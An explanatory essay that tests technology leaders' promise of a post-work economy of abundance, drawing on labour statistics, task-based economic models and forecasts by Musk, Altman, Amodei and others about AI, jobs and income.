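# Automation and a future without jobs: testing the promise of abundance

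## What it would take for people to live well without jobs

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. It has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, and most working-age people in rich countries still have a job. Several heads of technology companies now predict that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will end that pattern by producing so much that paid work becomes optional and everyone lives well without it. An economy in which most adults do not need a paid job and machines make most of the output without human workers is usually called a post-work economy.

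The technology leaders' prediction has two main groups of critics. Some economists and investors think work will not run out, because people keep finding new things to want and new ways to be useful. Other critics think work may well run out, or lose most of its value, but doubt that most people would be better off.

### Five claims in one promise

Part of the confusion comes from treating the promise as a single forecast. It contains at least five:

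1. Machines can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay.
2. The people whose work machines take over do not move to other paid work.
3. Output becomes abundant.
4. People without wages receive enough of that output.
5. They live well without jobs.

The next sections test these in turn. Any of them can hold while another fails. Machines might be able to do every existing job while people stay employed, because patients want human nurses or because new occupations appear. Mass joblessness could come without abundance if the machines were only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced. A country could also become very rich and leave most of its citizens poor.

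The second claim covers both people who stop working because no employer will offer them a wage worth having and people who stop because they no longer need the money. The technology leaders promise a life like that of the second group, which is possible only if the fourth claim is also true.

In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) similarly divides the difficulty into problems of distribution (who gets the income), contribution (how people without wages or taxable earnings add to shared resources), meaning, and the political power of the companies that develop the technology. Distribution is the fourth claim, and meaning belongs to the fifth. Contribution and power affect whether government payments to people without jobs would last once they had started.

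We also need a way to judge what counts as "abundant", and the British economist John Maynard Keynes offered a good one in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He separated absolute needs, such as a warm house, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, such as the best house in the street, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above other people. Keynes thought that growth could satisfy absolute needs within about a century, barring major wars and large population growth, but that relative needs might be insatiable. Automation can't give everyone the best house in the street, so the third claim is only worth testing for absolute needs. The fifth claim worried Keynes more, because he thought most of the rich people of his day, who already had leisure, had "failed disastrously" at using it.

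### Technological unemployment and how to measure it

The same essay made popular the term "technological unemployment", which Keynes defined as the unemployment that comes when "our discovery of means of economising the use of labour" outruns "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, a machine that destroys a thousand jobs causes no technological unemployment if a thousand others appear as quickly and the same people can take them.

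Keynes considered technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and expected people to share the remaining work by working much shorter weeks. As Susskind (2026) complains in *Work, Out of Reach*, Keynes never explained why new uses for labour might fail to turn up. Susskind distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. It is frictional when enough jobs exist but the people who lost theirs cannot or will not take them, because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or would rather stay out of work than accept a job at odds with their identity. It is structural when there is too little demand for human work. He expects frictional unemployment to matter more for now and in the medium run. In a post-work economy, though, the need for human work would itself have shrunk, and better matching of workers to vacancies would not reverse that.

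The unemployment rate is a poor guide to either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, counts people as unemployed only if they had no job in the survey week, were available for one, and had actively looked for one in the past four weeks, though people on temporary layoff need not have looked. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. Jobless people who give up looking are therefore left out of both the unemployed count and the labour force.

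The employment rate is the share of the whole population aged 16 and over, rather than of the labour force, that has a job. It leaves out the armed forces and residents of institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives both the unemployment and employment rates for October 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.1%, or 7.1 million people in a labour force of 170.7 million. The employment rate was 59.3%, or 163.6 million people in a population of 275.7 million. Another 105.0 million people were neither working nor looking for work, and 6.0 million of them said they wanted a job, nearly as many as were officially unemployed.

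In November the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% although employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to a labour force that had shrunk by about 178,000. The employment rate stayed at 59.3%, according to the Bureau's figures on Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). A payroll change of 6,000 is far too small to be statistically significant, so the month is an example of how unemployment can fall when the labour force shrinks, but it is weak evidence about the economy.

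The employment rate has weaknesses too. It falls when the population ages or more young people study, and it counts anyone who did one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so it would not show a collapse in working hours. It is still the better measure here because, if the technology leaders turned out to be right, nobody would be looking for a job and the unemployment rate might well be zero.

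### Jobs, tasks and the swap between people and machines

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, measures how much people produce with the equipment they have, but not how many workers employers will want. To understand that, economists now look at the separate tasks that make up a job, because a machine usually takes over some and leaves others. Software might write up a nurse's notes, for example, but be unable to lift the patient or calm him down.

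*The Economics of Work and Technology* (Susskind, 2025) describes two opposing effects that machines have on the demand for workers. They substitute for people at some tasks, and they complement people at the remaining tasks by making that work more productive or raising demand for it. Past generations worried about machines because substitution is easy to see, while the complementing effects are spread around the economy and much harder to spot. Until now, the complementing effects have outweighed substitution.

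How readily employers replace people with machines depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of machines to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. When the elasticity is high, as in a warehouse where a robot and a human picker can do the same round, a small difference in cost shifts a lot of work between people and machines. The elasticity between conventional lorries and drivers is close to zero, because each lorry on the road needs a driver however cheap lorries become. New technology can change the elasticity. A driverless lorry, for example, can replace the driver that a conventional lorry needs.

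The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, with the rest going to the owners of capital. In the standard model with two inputs, cheaper machines reduce the labour share if the elasticity is above one and raise it if the elasticity is below one. Workers' total pay can rise even when their share falls. If national income doubles while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers together receive a third more than before. At a share of 30% they would receive the same as before, and below that they would receive less, even though the country as a whole had grown richer.

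### A worked example: twice the output per hour

Suppose a town has 100 weavers who each weave 10 yards of cloth an hour and earn $20 an hour, and wages are the only cost. Cloth sells at $2 a yard, and customers buy 1,000 yards an hour. A better loom then lets each weaver make 20 yards an hour, and competition pushes the price down to $1. The town now needs one weaver for every 20 yards sold an hour, so the number of weavers it needs depends on how much more cloth people buy at the lower price.

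| Yards sold per hour at $1 | Weavers needed | Change in jobs | Price elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75 | −25 | about 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | none | 1 |
| 3,000 | 150 | +50 | about 1.6 |

The last column shows the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. It differs from the elasticity of substitution, which concerns producers. The example follows a model in Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If *L* is employment, *A* output per worker, *w* the wage and *D*(*p*) the amount customers buy at price *p*, then *p* = *w*/*A* and *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*. With wages and incomes fixed, a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by (elasticity − 1)%. An elasticity of 1.6 therefore means 0.6% more jobs, and an elasticity of 0.6 means 0.4% fewer.

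Real cloth has been through both phases. Bessen reports that in the nineteenth century, labour productivity in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much labour, leaving trade aside. Employment later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in the American broadwoven textile industry in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss. Bessen attributes the change to saturated demand. When cloth is expensive, most people have many unmet uses for it, so they buy much more when the price falls. Once they have enough clothes and curtains, further cuts increase sales very little.

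The model has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that competition passes the savings on to customers, and it covers only the industry that gets the machine. It also covers only machines that make workers more productive. Bessen sets aside machines that replace workers completely, which he considers rare. If the new loom ran without weavers, weaving employment would be zero in every row of the table, however much cloth people bought.

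### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The 25 weavers in the first row have lost their jobs, but customers now spend $1,500 an hour on cloth instead of $2,000. They can spend the $500 they save on haircuts, meals or music lessons, which pays for 25 workers at $20 an hour. Overlooking this new spending is what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people for good.

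The term "lump of labour" goes back to the British economist David Schloss, who wrote in the 1890s about a worker who had begun to make washers with a machine and felt he was taking work from his mates. According to a talk by Susskind on the blog Angry Bear, Schloss's answer was that cheaper washers would increase demand for them, and so create more work for the mates too. The think tank ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) argues more generally that savings from higher productivity return as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that people spend them, which creates jobs, mostly in occupations that already exist. The favourite historical example is farming, which employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Total employment did not fall, as the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model*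 (2020) points out.

*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a May 2026 essay by David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the common argument that predictions of permanent mass unemployment from AI make sense only if human wants stop growing just as intelligence becomes cheap. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods has a ceiling, since one person can own only so many smartphones, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is anywhere near its ceiling. His firm invests in technology companies, so it has a stake in the answer. He is still right on the narrow point that the argument "AI will do more, therefore people must do less" leaves out a step.

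He has shown that demand for goods and services will grow, but not that demand for people will grow with it. The $500 created 25 jobs only on the unstated assumption that people give the haircuts and music lessons. If machines supply those too, at a lower price, customers still spend the money and the economy still grows, but nobody hires the weavers. Susskind calls the mistake of assuming that people will do the new work the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". In HRM Online, he illustrates it with satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at their work today but, in a driverless car, makes the machine better at replacing them.

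The economist Wassily Leontief feared in the early 1980s that computers would do to people what tractors and cars had done to horses. Demand for transport soared after the car arrived, but machines met it, and no fall in the price of a horse was enough to create new work for horses on the old scale. The standard reply is that people, unlike horses, can move on to new and more complex tasks. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, attributes this reply to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. He answers that it holds for as long as people are better than machines at the new tasks, and that economists have tended to assume they will be.

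None of this shows that jobs will disappear. Susskind regards structural technological unemployment as possible but not inevitable, and people may keep some tasks because customers want a person to do them. The farm workers' history is also evidence that people remained the best choice for enough other work in the twentieth century, even as machines took over farm work. Whether that continues depends on what machines can do and what they cost.

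Both sides could also be partly right. Susskind notes that when demand for human work weakens, pay and conditions can worsen before the number of jobs falls. An economy might always have some task for everyone who wanted one, but at wages that many people would not think worth working for. The employment rate would then fall slowly or hardly at all, and the damage would appear first in lower wages and a smaller labour share of income.

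## What technology leaders promise and what they warn of

Elon Musk makes the boldest version of the promise. He runs Tesla, a carmaker developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and SpaceX, a rocket company that also builds AI. At an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, he predicted that work would be optional in perhaps "10, 20 years". Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* reports that he compared having a job in that future to growing vegetables in the backyard, which is harder than going to the shop but which some people enjoy. So he expects some people to keep working even though nobody will need the wage.

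That requires an income from somewhere else, which Musk calls "universal high income". The better-known universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test, that covers basic needs. Musk's payment would be large enough for a life of plenty. He was using the term by November 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would "be able to do everything" and that there would be no shortage of goods and services, as Fortune (2023) reported. More than two years later, Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little about what such an income would look like. In an April 2026 post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he added that the federal government should send the money as cheques, which he called the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI.

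Musk also thinks money will eventually lose its purpose. In November 2025 he guessed that this would happen "if you go out long enough". By July 2026 he put it about a decade away, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, explains Musk's reasoning that people want money only to buy goods and services, so it becomes pointless once machines make more of both than anyone could consume. On an earlier podcast, Musk described wages as a "database for labor allocation", roughly a record that steers people towards the work that needs doing, which would be unnecessary if machines did that work.

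The prediction that money will become irrelevant is hard to reconcile with the cheques, which are useful only while money still buys things. Perhaps the cheques are for the years before prices get close to zero. But Musk himself concedes that power, electricity and mass will still be limited. Someone will have to decide whether a megawatt heats homes or runs a data centre, and who gets Keynes's best house in the street, and prices are the usual way to decide. It is much more plausible that people will need less money to live well, and that would be enough to fulfil the promise of abundance.

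### How cheap labour would make other things cheap

Most of the optimists share an argument with one part about production and another about prices. Musk made the production argument at Davos on 22 January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he defines the output of a robot economy as the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots. The formula leaves out human workers, so a shortage of them cannot limit output. He expects billions of humanoid robots to outnumber people and produce so many goods and services that people run out of things to ask for.

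Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI will make products cheaper by doing the labour, which is a main cost at many stages of the supply chain. He gave the example of a house built by robots on land you already own, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site, which would cost little more than renting the robots. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he added that once robots can run the mines, lorries and factories needed to make robots, the robot workforce can expand itself.

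Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a house sells for $300,000, of which $180,000 is wages along the supply chain, from the quarry to the estate agent, and $120,000 goes to the owners of land and capital. If machines do all the human work at a tenth of the cost, and competition passes the saving on to the buyer, the price falls to $138,000. If they do it for nothing, the price is still $120,000. Robots that build robots would also lower the capital cost, but they can't make more land where people want to live. Altman's example leaves out the cost of land by assuming you already own the plot.

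Musk expects "significant deflation", a general fall in prices, because he thinks machines will increase output faster than governments can increase the money supply (Fortune, 2025).

At Davos he went further and said that a society cannot have both work that has to be done and abundance for all. He reasoned that if only some people can do the necessary work, its benefits stay narrow. This seems too strong. Keynes expected plenty to come with a short working week, and a country could be very rich while still relying on human surgeons or electricians. Whether necessary work rules out abundance depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down everything else.

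In an interview with Musk, Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, asked twice how the gains would spread beyond a few people. Musk answered that AI companies will seek as many customers as they can, and that the cost of AI is already low and "plummeting every year". That gives some reason to expect cheap AI services, but little reason to think people without wages will be able to pay their rent, since companies want customers who have money.

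### Abundance with conditions attached

The other optimists tend to be more careful about this last step. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and leads Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance". In a June 2025 interview with *WIRED*, he described AI that helps cure diseases and find new sources of energy, and thought such an era could begin around 2030 if everything went well. Two months later he told *The Guardian* that the gains would have to be distributed fairly, which he considered more of a political question. Hassabis relies less than Musk on robots replacing workers one for one. He expects abundance to come mainly from scientific discoveries, which could make people better off whether or not they still had jobs.

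Altman warned from the beginning, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, that AI would shift power from labour to capital and that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. He proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to citizens. Four years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he still expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never have afforded before. He also expected people to find new things to do, including some that would not look like real jobs to us, much as many present jobs would puzzle a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago.

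Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made the forecast with the shortest deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and other office workers do at a computer. The forecast is about tasks, so accountants could keep their jobs even if it came true, for example because clients want someone to hold responsible. For people who lose their income, Suleyman has suggested "universal basic provision", a phrase that emphasizes what people receive, rather than cash.

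When Musk said in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, the veteran Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla replied that he would add "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads this as a warning that inventing the technology and finding the political will to share its benefits are separate problems. Khosla linked his reply to his 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which estimates that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. If those jobs involve an average amount of work, that comes to 64% of all work. The remaining 36% could keep many people employed or could shrink as AI improves, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

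### The same growth, with a warning

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, shares many of Musk's expectations but does not welcome all of them. In May 2025 he predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, a forecast that eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs* also mentions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" for which social and political systems may not be mature enough.

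In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), his fullest treatment of jobs, Amodei calls enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wants companies and governments to minimise or prevent it. But he thinks growth could be extremely fast if AI becomes far better than people at most cognitive tasks, because it would speed up science, technology and business operations, and could help to build better AI. The same abilities would make AI a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier machine. He therefore fears that the economy will get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which growth happens without help and the hard part is giving everyone a share.

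Amodei considers lasting job loss a "decent possibility." Two mechanisms have helped workers recover from earlier automation. One is that lower prices increase demand, as they did for nineteenth-century cotton cloth. The other is comparative advantage: even if machines are better at everything, it can be more efficient to use them where their lead over people is largest and leave the rest to people. Amodei thinks AI may advance too fast for either mechanism to keep up. But speed alone would explain only a temporary loss. For the loss to last, AI must also be able to do the new work that appears, which is why Amodei puts as much weight on how broadly it replicates human cognition.

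Amodei and Musk differ most clearly over what to do during the transition. Amodei would accept some inefficiency to slow the loss of jobs, for example through tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, because he thinks society needs time to work out what people would live for without jobs. He considers that question more important than income, and he is optimistic about it because people still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. If job loss turns out to be large and permanent, he supports long-term income support. Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement alongside the essay.

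The optimists also see dangers. eWeek quotes Musk expecting "a lot of trauma and disruption along the way". In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript from his *Economist* interview, the interviewer reminds him that he once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk replies that the risk is "not zero" but that he has decided to look on the bright side, since he sees no way to stop the technology. Capital's *Elon Musk și Sam Altman se fac frați până trec puntea*, a Romanian article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 he and Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow AI development.

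### How the positions moved

Altman was long one of Silicon Valley's best-known supporters of a universal basic income. In May 2024 he floated the idea of giving everyone a share of compute, the computing power that runs AI systems, which people could use, sell or donate. By 2026 he doubted that cash payments alone would be enough. The difference could matter a good deal to someone without wages, because a fixed cash payment does not grow with the economy unless a government raises it. A share of compute would give its owner something that AI companies want to buy, though its value would fall if compute became plentiful.

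Musk's predictions about jobs have changed more abruptly. In April 2026 he recommended cheques for people who had lost their jobs to AI, and in July he told *The Economist* that AI and robots would eventually do most digital and physical jobs. On 29 September, beside President Donald Trump at the White House, he said that "jobs are going to change" and that they always have. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, reports that Musk predicted roles would evolve, without mass job loss, and cited Trump's point that unemployment had not risen. Musk still called an age of abundance with universal high income by far the most likely outcome.

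The statements can be consistent if he meant the next few years in September and the longer run in July. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, interprets him in roughly this way, as saying that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition. But Musk's example supports only the near-term claim. He recalled the buildings full of people, then called computers, who worked out bank interest by hand until digital machines took over. Employment as a whole survived the loss of their occupation, so the case supports the economists who think work will not run out. It gives no reason to expect that work will become optional or that anyone will need a universal high income.

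At the same event, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," according to *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and 26.7 million had no insurance at any point in the previous year. Musk replied that jobs have always changed, which did not answer the reporter's question about how people without wages would get the care.

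### Which forecasts can fail

Some of these predictions will prove right or wrong by a set date, while others depend on conditions that technology leaders could cite to excuse almost any result.

| Speaker, date | Forecast | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Up to half of entry-level office jobs could disappear | 2030 | "Could", so a possibility |
| Hassabis, June 2025 | An era of radical abundance begins | About 2030 | Everything goes well |
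| Musk, November 2025 | Work is optional | 2035 to 2045 | A lot of work to get there |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI automates most office tasks | August 2027 | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Extremely fast growth | None | AI far better than people at most cognitive tasks |
| Musk, July 2026 | Anyone can have anything they can think of | 2036 | No world war |
| Khosla, July 2026 | Money does not matter | 2036 | Politics permits it |
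| Musk, September 2026 | Jobs change, and universal high income follows | None | "Most likely", so not certain |

Musk's long-range dates deserve less weight than his confidence suggests. At Davos he said he did not know what would happen in ten years, but six months later he invited *The Economist* to check his forecast in 2036. He also ended the Davos conversation by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. That preference for optimism is a reason to discount his predictions a little. Some of his shorter-range forecasts will be easier to check. He said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest, and that Tesla would probably be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

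The 2036 forecast also depends on several things happening together, which Hilotin lists as much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing capacity, among others. If each of these four had an independent 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all of them would be about 41%. Better AI would help to design robots and factories, so they are not independent and the real chance would be higher, though no higher than 80%. Nothing in the list ensures that people without wages receive the output.

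The leaders say very little about how the gains would be shared. Hassabis and Khosla leave this to politics. Musk talks of government cheques and told *The Economist* that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", though he also believes that companies in search of customers will spread the gains anyway. Amodei is more specific and suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, but he presents these as options for a government to choose from. The promise may still be true, but the part about who gets the output is mostly a hope or a recommendation, without the kind of argument the leaders give for the part about production.

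All six men have money at stake. They run companies that sell AI or, in Khosla's case, invest in them. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* that the listing of SpaceX in June 2026 made Musk the world's first trillionaire. A forecast that everyone will want a robot is good for a company that makes robots, and a warning that AI could replace half of junior office staff also advertises how capable the product is. But these financial interests can't tell us who is right. The investors at Andreessen Horowitz profit from AI too, and their firm published the essay that called the job apocalypse a fantasy. People with much the same interest have made incompatible predictions about jobs, so at least some of them must be wrong for reasons unrelated to what they own.

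## The case that work will not run out

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts forecasters into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade. The "patient" expect unreliable systems and slow adoption to spread the change over several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The patient may well be right about timing, but a delay wouldn't show that work will last. A stronger case, built on ideas many labour economists share, starts from the assumption that AI will become very capable and gives reasons why anyone would still pay people.

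### How automation can raise the demand for workers

The usual framework comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task from people, which lowers the labour share. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more people for the tasks they still do. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) calls this the productivity effect. New tasks can also appear in which people have the advantage. This is called reinstatement, and in the model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour.

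Without new tasks, the demand for labour rises only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. Workers' total pay equals the labour share multiplied by output. Suppose the labour share is 60% and machines take over tasks worth 1% of national income. The share drops to 59%, a fall of about 1.7%, so total pay rises only if output grows by more than that.

Output grows more the cheaper machines are relative to workers. In a simple version of the model, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, and the numbers of workers and machines stay the same. Output then grows by 1% times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human cost to the machine cost.

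| Machine's cost compared with a person's | Output | Labour share | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | +0.1% | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| Half | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| A fifth | +1.6% | −1.7% | −0.1% |
| A tenth | +2.3% | −1.7% | +0.6% |

In this example, workers gain only if the machine costs less than about a fifth of what a person costs, so a mediocre machine is more likely to harm them than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre automation "so-so" because it displaces workers while barely raising productivity. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them.

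The outlook is better for workers if investors respond by building more machines. If they can keep adding machines at the same rental price, owners earn no more per machine than before, and competition passes the cost saving on to workers. The average wage then rises even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, as long as people still have some tasks to do.

The task model allows for technology to lower wages. *Tasks at Work* (2026) explains that earlier models assumed every technology made workers or machines more productive. In the standard ones, technology that helped skilled workers always raised the pay of low-skilled workers too. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that US employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. New tasks have appeared throughout modern history,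 but not always fast enough to replace the ones people lost.

### What happens when one task becomes free

Suppose an economy makes nothing but restaurant meals, and each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of serving. A hundred workers make 50 meals an hour, so each can earn half a meal an hour. Then a machine takes over all the cooking, which is half the work, at no cost. The cooks become waiters, the 100 workers serve 100 meals an hour, and each worker's pay doubles to one meal an hour. Serving is now the bottleneck, the task that must expand for output to keep growing.

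More generally, if a share *s* of the original working time must stay human, each meal needs only *s* times as much labour as before. The same workers can then make at most 1/*s* times as many meals. If *s* is 5%, output can rise twentyfold. Khosla's estimate that AI could do 64% of all work leaves 36% for people, which would limit output to about 2.8 times its present level. The need for human work therefore protects jobs but also limits the abundance that technology leaders promise.

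Now suppose a robot can wait tables and rents for the price of a tenth of a meal an hour. No restaurant will pay a person more than that for the same service. Pay falls by 90%, to a fifth of what it was before any automation, while output can grow as fast as the owners can add robots. Wages rose until the robot arrived, so rising wages don't show that the next machine will help workers too.

The 1/*s* ceiling assumes that every meal needs its full hour of service, but customers might fetch their own food if waiters became expensive. The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily an economy can use more of one task in place of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output rises if machines do some tasks at no cost while the amount of everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *c* of costs and the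 elasticity is *σ*, output rises to (1/(1 − *c*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times its old level.

| Elasticity between tasks | GDP gain if software becomes free (2% of GDP) | GDP gain if half of all labour, the cognitive half, becomes free (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If the elasticity of substitution is one or more, there is no ceiling on how much automation can raise GDP. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which free cognitive labour would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. The bottleneck argument depends heavily on this number, and AI could change it by inventing ways to do without the human part. Experience with computers suggests that bottlenecks tend to persist. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100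 million times more productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Bottlenecks also exist inside single jobs. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which doing one task badly spoils the rest, much as one faulty seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Their model multiplies the quality of the tasks together. Suppose a consultant spends two hours on each of four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software does two of the tasks equally well, the consultant can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the software were only half as good, output would still be 16. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other.

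This protects a consultant much better than a lorry driver. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that about 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and that a long-haul driver's work is mostly driving. A haulage company that automates the driving saves the whole wage, so it has a strong reason to invest, whereas a firm that automates one of a consultant's seven or eight tasks still needs a consultant. But once software can do all but one of those tasks, the firm has just as strong a reason to automate the last one. A job like this could become more valuable for years and then disappear quite suddenly.

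### Higher wages from a smaller share

Workers' pay can rise while their share of income, the labour share, falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labour share that gives the highest average wage depends only on capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labour share raises average wages when the share is above that level and reduces them when it is below. The proof assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all capital and labour doubles output.

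They then estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries they examine. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. The American share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, and they estimate that this decline accounts for about 16% of real wage growth over the period. Better technology and more capital per worker explain most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, and they estimate that this rise reduced wage growth by about 6%.

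The result depends on why labour's share of income falls. New products, new processes and investment can raise wages in the way Autor and Kausik describe, but they expect pay to fall along with labour's share if dominant companies use their market power to take more of the income. They also warn that a higher average wage can hide losses in some sectors, and that a lower labour share increases inequality because few people own much capital.

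Their figures are also fragile because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of money. Apart from a small correction, the percentage wage gain from a 1% fall in the labour share is the share times that logarithm, minus one. With a share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour worked, the gain is about 2.2%. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm turns negative and the gain becomes a loss of about 2%. The direction of an economic effect should not depend on whether we count in dollars or thousands of dollars, so the 16% figure deserves little weight.

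The general point holds without it, but that point concerns modest changes from where we are now. For a given amount of capital, the wage in their own equations is zero when the labour share is zero.

### Paying for a person

Even if robots could cook and serve a meal perfectly, some customers might still want a waiter. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services where the customer is paying partly for a person's involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut store staffing, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas.

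Imas expects the relational sector to grow because automation makes other things cheaper, which leaves people with more to spend, and richer people already spend more on such services. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. He puts employment in the relational categories at nearly 50 million, a little under a third of American workers. That figure overstates how many jobs are safe, because hospitals and hotels also employ people whom customers never meet, such as payroll clerks.

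Even a mild taste for human work could greatly increase workers' share of spending. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, gives the example of someone whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*), where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human service. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. If *L* stays at 1, workers receive 12% of spending when *K* is 2, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, the price of those goods falls faster than the quantity rises, so nearly all spending goes to human service, which is still scarce.

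The evidence that people pay more for human work is mixed. Imas and a colleague found that buyers would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some other people, chosen at random, could not have it. That shows a taste for exclusivity, which a company could satisfy with a one-of-a-kind machine-made product. In a later experiment with art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Human involvement seems to make a product feel more exclusive, at least for art.

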